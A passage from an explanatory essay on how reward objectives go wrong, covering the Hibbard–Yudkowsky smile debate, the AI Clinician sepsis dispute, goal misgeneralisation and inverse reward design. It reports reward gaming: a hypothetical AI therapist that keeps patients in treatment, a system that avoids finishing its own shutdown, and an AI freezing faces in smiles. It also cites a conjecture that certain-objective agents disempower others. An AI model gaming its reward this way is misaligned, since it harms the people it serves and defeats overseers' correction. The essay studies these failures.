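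People easily produce such blends when they judge a system's behaviour, because they consider what will probably happen next. Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices assume that people judge only what they have just seen. If people instead compare single steps by their likely consequences, these methods can learn the value of each state and treat it as the reward.

Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often start treatment by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. A system rewarded for each success might keep asking for one minute, since a cured patient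 would leave and bring no more reward. A system rewarded for steps towards shutting itself down could likewise collect more reward by never finishing.

The theorem covers only the three-state model, and the therapist is hypothetical. A responsible provider would notice the endless one-minute exercises and correct them. But Marklund and colleagues point out that the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

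### Smiles as a measure of happiness

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using human happiness as the reward for intelligent machines. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and designers would build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as a fixed reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a reward. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

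In an email, Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine could tell a smiley face from a human one but might still put them in the same category. If the training examples contain human smiles, dogs and boats, then "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit them equally well, and nothing in a new picture settles which category the designer meant.

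Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to find camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, he says the story may not be true. He argued that a far larger network could have made the same mistake with the same photographs. He had also written in an earlier email that a young AI cannot make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as wrong until the AI is too powerful to correct.

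Hibbard replied that people largely agree on what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a web page that followed the exchange, he called the galaxy scenario contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. His 2004 design, which he quoted during the exchange, had already replaced the fixed recogniser with a process that keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with their agreement as its reward. A second process learns behaviour that makes them happy. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with recognising agreement, since tiny loudspeakers repeating "Yes! Good job!" might count.

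Hibbard reasonably expected capable machines to learn ordinary human concepts, but a machine can know what people mean by happiness without trying to bring it about. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples. He still expects it to pursue high ratings rather than happiness, because training rewards the ratings.

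*Magical Categories* also argues that even if the machine counted exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard concedes that his original proposal might lead AI to alter people so that they express more happiness.

Another critic, Robin Lee Powell, suggested in 2006 that the machine would leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard answered that the reward should be long-term life satisfaction, which most people would not see in someone in that condition. This rules out the simplest failure, but a designer still has to choose among measures of happiness that often give different results. A participant in the ratings dialogue recalls that queues took up 95 per cent of his time at a theme park but only about 30 per cent of his memory of it. Shortening the queues would therefore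 improve a system's score much less if the score were based on visitors' memories than if it were based on how they felt at the time.

In his emails, Hibbard also set out conditions for combining the happiness of many people. The system should average it, give unhappiness extra weight, and count anyone who has died as maximally unhappy. That last rule removes an incentive to kill. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5. If the system dropped the dead from the average, the unhappier patient's death would raise it to 0.9. Counting death as 0 lowers it to 0.45 instead. But the protection weakens as a person's life gets worse, and someone who already scores 0 has none, since their death would leave the average unchanged. Yudkowsky dismissed the conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" because they didn't address how the machine would classify anything.

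Hibbard's 2014 book proposes a different safeguard against an AI altering people. The AI models each person as they are today and has the model score a simulated future from 0 to 1. Changing someone's values later would not raise the score, because the model of their present self does the scoring. The AI regularly relearns its models as people change, since Hibbard would regard an AI serving outdated values as a catastrophe. This design addresses the problem of permanent smiles, but it requires remarkably accurate models of everyone. The score is still a proxy for welfare, because the simulated person judges the future from a short audiovisual tour, which might not show some harms.

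### Adding up welfare after perfect measurement

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that even if someone solved these problems and could measure each person's welfare exactly, no formula could combine the measurements in a way that meets every reasonable demand. He draws on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Four populations can illustrate one of the theorems he cites, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In this example, 100 represents an excellent life, and 1, 2 and 3 represent lives barely worth living.

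| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| B | 1 million at 101 and 1 billion at 1 | 1,101 million | 1.1 |
| C | 1,001 million at 2 | 2,002 million | 2 |
| D | 1,001 million at 3 | 3,003 million | 3 |

B seems no worse than A, since it makes the original million better off and adds people whose lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it removes a huge inequality and raises the average. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. Together, these judgements imply that D is better than A. That contradicts another judgement many people would make, that A is at least as good as D because no number of barely worthwhile lives could outweigh a million excellent ones.

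Any formula that ranks every outcome has to reject at least one of them. Maximising the total ranks D above A, a result philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average ranks B far below A, although the change leaves nobody in A worse off. A designer might combine total and average welfare at a fixed exchange rate, but Eckersley warns that a rate chosen for today's population could fail if technology allowed a much larger one. For example, a rate that gives the total and the average equal influence among 8 billion people would give the total 100 times as much influence as the average among 800 billion.

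Eckersley also applies the argument to official measures, including the value of a statistical life and the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by its quality. A formula learned from people's choices has the same problem if it still ranks every outcome.

He proposes making the objective uncertain. One version lets a system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two of the judgements in such a cycle must then remain uncertain, because if only one did, the others would settle it. The other version gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n judgements in a cycle, so their probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1, and some judgement must have a probability of 1/n or more. For the four populations above, at least one judgement therefore has a 25 per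 cent or greater chance of being broken. The system could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise ask a person, or choose at random among options with enough support.

Eckersley acknowledges that this leaves a system unsure how to act. It might do nothing, ask for help or pick at random, and he considers none of these ideal. Hibbard had taken the opposite view in 2014. He argued that an agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to choose between two actions, and that if people don't give powerful AI complete preferences, some non-human process will make the remaining choices. Societies already make such comparisons when they decide how much to spend on each person's health care. Eckersley's proposal works better when there is time to consult someone, but that person still faces the same conflict.

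Another response is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do with the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into an AI system while people disagree so widely. He also suspects that certainty is itself dangerous. He conjectures, but does not prove, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of goals.

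Eckersley argues that these tensions matter even for today's limited systems, because bureaucracies and decision-support tools already face them on a smaller scale, for instance when they divide medical resources among treatments that affect lifespan, quality of life and fertility. The four-population argument applies only where a decision can change how many people exist. The hospital cart's choice of corridor changes that number only when someone dies, but a system that allocates fertility treatment changes it routinely.

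## What a system learns when it is scored on life and death

Death is easier to count than pain or happiness, so a designer who scores a medical system on survival avoids many of the problems with proxies. But the system gets its score only after the treatment is over, and the score doesn't specify a dose. The system must learn from past cases which decisions made survival more likely, and it can get this wrong even when everyone accepts the objective.

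### How the AI Clinician turns survival into doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained the AI Clinician on hospital records, because an untrained system learning by trial and error on real patients would harm some of them. Researchers call learning from existing records in this way offline reinforcement learning.

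The data came mainly from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and the team used four-fifths of these for training. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour periods, each described by 48 items such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted these periods into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. In each state the system can choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

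The team then built a table of probabilities by counting how often each action in each state had led to every other state. The only rewards, 100 points for 90-day survival and −100 for death, came at the end of a patient's record.

The system chooses a dose by working backwards from those final rewards. Suppose that in some state a low dose leads to a recovering state worth 80 points in 60 per cent of cases and to a worsening state worth −20 in the rest. The low dose then has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20, or 40. If a high dose leads to each state half the time, its expected value is 30, so the system recommends the low dose. That choice changes the value of the current state, which affects the values of the states that lead to it. The system repeats the calculation until its recommendations stop changing.

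Using records from 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome, the team estimated that the system's choices would earn 84.5 points on average, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. Death rates were also lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to those the system recommended. This doesn't show that the doses saved them, because patients who are easy to treat may be more likely both to survive and to receive a standard dose.

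### The dispute over its recommendations

The original team built 500 versions of their model. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed from the published results that in most of these versions, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors did.

This happens because researchers score a policy that nobody has followed by giving most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. For a no-drug policy, those patients received no drugs and were the least ill. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician gained in a similar way. When it disagreed with the doctors about a very sick patient who died, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the system's score.

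In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score was meaningless, for the reason above, but defended the system's own score. They argued that if a bias towards healthy patients had dominated, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This answers the charge that the system simply learned to withhold drugs, but it doesn't show how much the choice of patients raised its score. The team acknowledged that the scoring method can be biased.

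Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and plotted its advice for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum, and the rebuilt system advised no treatment. The original team called this a cherry-picked case from a different model. The rebuilt version used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so it had no examples of patients who needed only one of these treatments or neither. The patient's doctors had also tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests that the records omitted something important.

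The two groups disagreed most clearly about the reward. Jeter and colleagues blamed the 90-day score for the system's failure to learn that low blood pressure calls for treatment, since the score gave no reward for keeping the pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues answered that survival is what matters to patients. Trials had found no difference in death rates between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes made long-term survival worse. On their account, rewarding good blood pressure would teach the system a habit that senior doctors try to train out of junior ones.

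In its reply, the team stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses to patients. As a precaution, the team had let it choose only actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had taken the action it recommended. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, at most 5 per cent had.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe two further hazards. The system considers only the patient's current state, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Electronic records also miss some of the fluid a patient loses, and the system might advise more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged.

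### Counting dangerous decisions

Earlier arguments had been about single patients. In their safety study, Festor and colleagues, who included members of the original team, counted cases instead. Expert clinicians helped them define four hazards, and they searched 984,269 data points from the Boston hospital for situations where each could arise.

| Hazard | Data points at risk | Doctors made the dangerous choice |
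|---|---|---|
| Almost no treatment despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid for a patient already overloaded with it | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

In total, doctors made one of these choices at 21,489 data points, and the original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. The AI Clinician did significantly better than the doctors on three of the hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table, which had only 661 data points, could have been chance. After retraining with the 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision, its total fell to 18,929.

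A system scored only on survival made fewer dangerous choices than doctors did, although nobody had given it a rule about blood pressure. But the reduction was small. For every 100 dangerous choices by doctors, the system made about 93, and the version that was also explicitly penalised for such choices made 88.

The exchange rate is one possible explanation. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so, ignoring the discount, 30 points equal a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. If the system estimates that a dangerous choice improves a patient's chances by more than that, it still recommends the choice, whether or not the estimate is sound.

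Grouping patients into states may also weaken the penalty. Suppose one patient in ten in a given state has very low blood pressure, and the system must recommend the same dose for all ten. Withholding treatment then incurs the penalty for only one patient in ten. The average penalty is 3 points, and a gain of 1.5 percentage points in estimated survival would offset it. Dividing patients more finely would restore the full penalty but leave fewer records in each state.

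Some of the remaining choices may also have been right. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some probably remained in the data. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage, and they may tolerate low pressure in a patient who is otherwise doing well. The ideal number of such choices is therefore above zero, though no one knows by how much.

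The study also estimated the average score of each policy: 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the penalised one and 0 for the doctors. The drop to 90 is unsurprising, since the penalised version could lose points that the original could not. The doctors' score is harder to believe, because on a scale from −100 to 100 an average of 0 would mean that half the patients died. Komorowski and colleagues had reported a death rate of 22.5 per cent in their data, which corresponds to an average of about 55. The counts of dangerous choices are more reliable, because they come from comparing recommendations directly, without guessing what would have happened to the patients.

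### Why a late score leaves so much open

An objective that counts only survival ranks every complete treatment policy, but a system learning from records has to estimate that ranking. With 750 states and 25 actions, it has 18,750 combinations to evaluate. The training records contained about 13,700 admissions averaging roughly 14 periods each, which gives an average of about ten examples per combination. Doctors favour some doses over others, so many combinations had far fewer, and the team removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

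Mistakes may matter most in rare emergencies, where there is the least data. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that sudden deterioration is so uncommon in the records that the AI Clinician takes almost no account of it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that neural networks, which can generalise between similar patients without sorting them into fixed groups, are also unlikely to perform well where data are sparse.

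The delay creates a separate problem, which researchers call credit assignment. A patient may receive 18 doses in three days and die two months later. The single score of −100 doesn't show which dose was wrong, or whether any was, because a very ill patient can die after excellent care. A strong patient can also survive poor treatment.

A single patient's outcome reveals little about which dose is better. Suppose one dose saves one more patient in 100 than the alternative, where about 20 per cent die. The better dose earns 2 points more on average, but individual scores have a standard deviation of 80. Even in a randomised trial, each dose would need about 12,800 patients before the difference was twice its standard error. The AI Clinician's table of probabilities reduces the problem by tracing outcomes back through intermediate states, but the table depends on the same limited records.

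A bigger number wouldn't help, because it adds no information about which dose keeps a patient alive. If the designer replaced 100 with 1,000, the better dose would score 20 points more, but the standard deviation would rise to 800.

When the data contain so little information, details of the training can determine what a system recommends. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* tested a neural network that recommends sepsis treatment. Its recommendations could change significantly with changes to the reward, the length of each time period or even the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the network's starting point. Two developers could therefore use the same objective and the same records and still produce systems that recommend different treatments.

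### Weighing deaths against pain

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* tested the effect of adding a penalty for death to the short-term goal of reducing pain. The study used data from 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults to train two policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other types of sedative. One policy was rewarded only for reducing reported pain. The other also lost points if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, with mortality weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Both had an incentive to stay close to the doses that doctors had given.

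Nobody followed either policy's advice, so the researchers measured how closely each patient's real treatment matched it and how that patient fared. Closer agreement with either policy correlated with less pain. Agreement with the pain-only policy also correlated with slightly higher mortality (0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while agreement with the joint policy correlated with lower mortality (−0.316).

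The difference came mainly from patients with several other illnesses. For them, the pain-only policy gave more opioids and restricted propofol, while the joint policy reduced opioids and used more propofol. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have inferred frailty from other measurements. For one very frail patient, the joint policy's low opioid doses matched clinical guidelines.

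The correlations alone cannot show that the joint policy would save lives. The pain-only policy tended to recommend the doses that doctors already gave to patients with many illnesses. Those patients die more often whatever dose they receive, so agreement with the policy would correlate with higher mortality even if the doses were harmless. The joint policy departed from the usual doses for the same patients, which would produce the opposite correlation. The study describes its findings as preliminary associations, but they show that the mortality term changed the policy's recommendations, mostly for the patients for whom drug side effects are most dangerous.

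### Mortality as a reward or as a check

The sedation study suggests that a designer should include deaths in the reward, but Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDR* for keeping them out. They compared several ways of rewarding systems for treating sepsis, setting ventilators and controlling continuous dialysis. One reward used only the familiar 100 points for survival and −100 for death. Their own method, medR, uses a language model to write a reward that adds points for improvements in the patient's condition and deducts points for heavy treatment. The researchers use deaths to check the candidate rewards, preferring those with higher totals for patients who survived and stayed stable.

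The table shows the estimated scores, where higher is better. For medR it gives the better of two versions.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival-only reward | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| medR | −12.4 | −18.4 | −34.7 |

In sepsis and ventilation, the policy trained with the survival-only reward scored lowest of all the trained policies. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "superstitious learning", in which a system credits a treatment for a recovery that would have happened anyway. But in dialysis, the survival-only policy came second, and the uncertainty was too large to separate it from medR.

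The scores also depend on the reward used to calculate them. Xu and colleagues used one written by another language model, so the scores measure how well each policy satisfies that reward, which the survival-only policy wasn't trained to do. That policy's agreement with the doctors of sepsis patients who survived was 25.4 per cent, only a little lower than medR's 27.7 per cent. The results support the claim that a late score is hard to learn from, but they don't show that more patients would live under medR.

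Xu and colleagues counted only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They reason that a system should be scored on outcomes it can control, and that counting a death 60 days later might teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Their choice conflicts with the AI Clinician's 90-day score and with the sedation study, which counted later deaths because a drug's harm may appear after the patient has left. A short window makes the cause of a death easier to identify but misses harms that take longer to appear.

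In the medR experiments, rewarding the patient's condition at every step with simple rewards for stability encouraged systems to keep patients safe without improving their condition, much like the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model that lingered on an intermediate step. medR is designed to prevent this by rewarding improvement and reducing the available points over time.

A survival score also treats all survivors alike. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read hospital discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 to 5. A survivor with severe lasting complications got a 3, and one who recovered well got a 5. The researchers then trained a reward to reproduce these rankings. The resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery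 from shock than policies trained on outcomes such as survival, with similar mortality. A score based only on deaths cannot distinguish between policies that have similar death rates but differ in how well patients recover.

### The limits of testing on old records

Almost all of this evidence comes from records of patients whom the systems did not treat. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested their systems on people in a prospective trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

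Historical data can mislead developers in both training and testing. Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* describes an analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* of a common mistake in the timing of sepsis data. The mistake lets later information influence the description of a patient's condition before a treatment decision. Because the test data usually contain the same mistake, a system trained on such data appears to perform well. According to the report, a system with this flaw could give too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Once the researchers corrected the timing in their simulations, the system neither raised nor lowered mortality.

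Jeter and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with the AI Clinician's four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one period. The summary of that period may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, and the system could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

### When a correct objective produces the wrong goal

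These errors are about what treatments do, so better records would fix many of them. Better records would not prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its objective is correct.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent still had the skills to avoid enemies and obstacles.

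A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how a success rate can hide the problem. After training on 100,000 levels, its agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels where the coin's position was random. A baseline agent, used to estimate how many coins an agent would collect merely in passing, got 55.5 per cent. The researchers also saw the trained agent continue to the right past coins it had missed.

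More varied training reduces the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level. The variation only had to make running to the end a less reliable way of earning points, without covering every position.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) expresses this condition with two proportions, α and β. α is the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour, and β is the same share once the system is in use. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0, and it matters most when β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun training, α was essentially 0.

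### A correct penalty that teaches the wrong lesson

The same thing can happen with a penalty for harming people. Suppose the hospital cart has a camera and can stop for anyone in its way. The cart earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 point for the time taken by a stop, and loses 300 for knocking someone over. The designer has thought carefully about these numbers and endorses them. On one trip in 100, someone steps into the cart's path.

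The designer trains the cart in a simulator where all the people are staff in blue uniforms. The cart could learn to stop for people or to stop for anything blue. Either rule avoids every collision in training. In the hospital, half the people it meets are patients and visitors in other colours.

| Average score per trip | Stop for people | Stop for blue |
|---|---|---|
| In training, λ = 300 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
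| In training, λ = 10,000 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| In the hospital, λ = 300 | 9.99 | 8.50 |
| In the hospital, λ = 10,000 | 9.99 | −40.0 |

In training, the two rules score the same at any harm weight because neither incurs the penalty. Which one the cart learns depends on what its camera and learning algorithm pick up most easily. In the hospital, the objective correctly ranks the blue rule far lower, but that ranking no longer affects the cart if training has ended. A cart that learned the blue rule will then drive into visitors and stop for blue laundry bags.

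We can write the difference between the two rules in training as

$$\text{difference} = q\,\alpha\,(\lambda - c)$$

where q is the chance of meeting someone on a trip, α is the share of those people who are not in blue, and c is the cost of stopping. If α is 0, the difference is 0 however large λ is. If one person in 1,000 wears another colour, the difference is about 0.003 points per trip at a weight of 300 and 0.1 at 10,000. A higher weight can therefore strengthen the lesson from a rare case, but only if the case occurs at all. Dressing a tenth of the simulated people in other colours would raise the difference to 0.3 without any change to the weight.

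The AI Clinician calculates its recommendations from a table of estimated outcomes, so wrong estimates could explain the dangerous doses in the sepsis studies without goal misgeneralisation. To show that it had learned a different goal, researchers would have to find that its mistakes consistently served that goal, as the CoinRun agent's mistakes took it to the end of the level.

### Early goals can outlast later training

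A designer who discovers the problem can retrain the cart with visitors in ordinary clothes, but recent experiments suggest the original training may still matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first.

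The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair. For each agent, they fitted a simple ranking of the objects using some of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the ranking correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, even though training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

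Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross was more likely to pursue other crosses than other red objects. The reward did not favour either feature, because both had identified the goal equally well in training. The preference came from the way the network learned.

The agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned the new feature less well. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with significantly different preferences.

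A second round of training might therefore leave some of the cart's old rule in place. If the visitors in the new simulation also often wore blue, the cart could do well by relying more heavily on the colour it already recognised. This is an extrapolation, because the maze agents pursued objects and had no penalty for harming anyone. But leading AI systems also go through several stages of training, some of them meant to shape their values. A designer who adds a harm penalty in a late stage cannot assume that it replaces what the system learned earlier.

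Brown and Young also built a model to predict such effects. It represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The model predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it.

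## When conditions differ from those the designer had in mind

Even without goal misgeneralisation, a system can learn exactly the objective its designer wrote and still injure people, because the designer had only certain situations in mind. The objective then works well in the situations where the designer tried it and badly in some others.

### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so her formula rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Once in use, the robot comes to a field of lava. The formula has no penalty for lava, and the shortest route goes through it.

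Alice could add a penalty for lava, but she cannot list everything the robot might meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat her formula as evidence about what she wants. She chose it because it worked on grass and dirt. A formula with an enormous penalty for lava would have worked equally well there, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. A robot that considers where she tested the formula would treat both versions as equally likely to be what she meant.

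Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the true objective from the formula the designer wrote. It assumes that the better a formula's results in the training environment, judged by the true objective, the more likely the designer is to write it.

Suppose every candidate objective is a weighted sum of things such as minutes taken, metres of grass and collisions. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, then gives

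$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, w̃ is the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ is the average amount of each thing (minutes, grass, collisions) in the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. P(w) is the prior, or how plausible each candidate was before the designer wrote anything, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing formulas. The numerator is large if w scores the training behaviour highly. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same quantity over every formula the designer could have written, and dividing by it prevents a candidate from being rated more probable just because it scores all behaviour highly.

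### A harm weight as evidence

Suppose the designer of the hospital cart tests it on floors with no oxygen tubes, and the formula has no term for running over one. The cart crosses zero tubes in testing under any formula, so the weight on tubes affects neither the numerator nor Z̃(w). If the weights are independent in the prior, a cart that treats the formula as evidence remains exactly as uncertain about that weight as it was before. A cart that takes the formula literally gives zero weight to cutting off a patient's oxygen.

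Even when a harm did occur in testing, a successful test narrows its weight only to a range. The cart took the back route with a harm weight of 300, but it would have done so at any weight between about 222 and 8,000. Below that range the corridor scores higher, and above it the cart stays in its bay. If the designer makes no mistakes, the test supports every weight in the range equally.

On ordinary floors, every weight in the range leads to the same choice. If waxing the floors makes both routes five times as dangerous, the back route is worth 8 − λ/200, where λ is the weight. The cart should then still set off at a weight of 300, but stay put at any weight above 1,600. The designer would learn more from another test than from further thought about the number. If the designer watches the cart use the back route on waxed floors and approves, the range narrows to between 222 and 1,600.

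### Planning for the worst plausible objective

A system with many plausible objectives still has to choose an action. Averaging over the objectives would discard the uncertainty, because it gives the same result as a single formula with the average weights. Suppose the cart can reach a ward by crossing an oxygen tube, for 10 points, or by going round it, for 8, and three values for crossing the tube are equally plausible.

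| Value of crossing the tube | Score for crossing | Score for going round |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 30 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| −20 | −10 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | −10 | 8 |

A cart that goes by the average drives over the tube. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead take a sample of plausible weights, score each route by whichever weights in the sample are worst for it, and choose the route with the highest such score:

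$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

where ξ is a route and φ(ξ) lists what it involves. By this rule, the cart goes round.

In a stricter version, the robot picks the worst weights separately at each step of the route. This version was more reliable in preliminary tests. It works if each dangerous terrain is penalised by at least one sample, whereas the version for whole routes needs a single sample that penalises all of them at once.

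Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because weights measure only how much better one thing is than another. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tries to stay there. If it is the robot's average behaviour in training, the robot tries to behave as it did then. Training behaviour worked best in these tests, probably because the test grids resembled the training grids.

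### Results in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated grids they called Lavaland. The training grid was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while 5 per cent of the test grid was lava. They measured how often a robot's route touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava. Robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided lava far more reliably than robots that followed the written formula literally.

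Another version gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that followed the formula literally could head for the lava if the formula relied on the first sensor. Training gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors registered as a target.

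The same reasoning could help the cart whose formula defines harm as contact with its bumper. If every fall in testing involved a contact, the designer might have meant to penalise falls or contacts. A cautious cart would avoid both, so it would give more room to the patient who breaks a hip by jumping aside. This works only if the cart can detect falls as well as contacts.

In the harder tests, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer's formula scored those numbers directly, the cautious robot still avoided lava. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava and could easily label some of it as target. Many harm penalties depend on a detector in the same way. If the detector labels a sleeping visitor as a laundry bag, caution about the weights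 may not help, because the mistake happens before the weights are applied.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In a hospital, this caution could harm patients, because a cart carrying urgent blood supplies would take the long way round a new type of floor mat. On the waxed floors, a cart that considered every weight up to 8,000 would not leave its bay, though its designer might have been happy for it to go.

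Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the system will need to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. The system offers a few candidate formulas, the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour, and the system updates its probabilities.

The method also cannot find an objective that the prior leaves out. If a robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would match what Alice wants. If a cart records only its position and its collisions, no set of weights can express the harm of waking patients with its noise. The model assumes that designers make random errors, but real designers may all forget the same kinds of harm. The calculation also becomes slow in complicated environments, because the system has to work out what each candidate formula would have led to in training.

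### Harm as a comparison

Inverse reward design assumes that the true objective can be expressed as a formula based on what happens. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that such formulas leave out whether the system caused a bad outcome or merely failed to prevent it.

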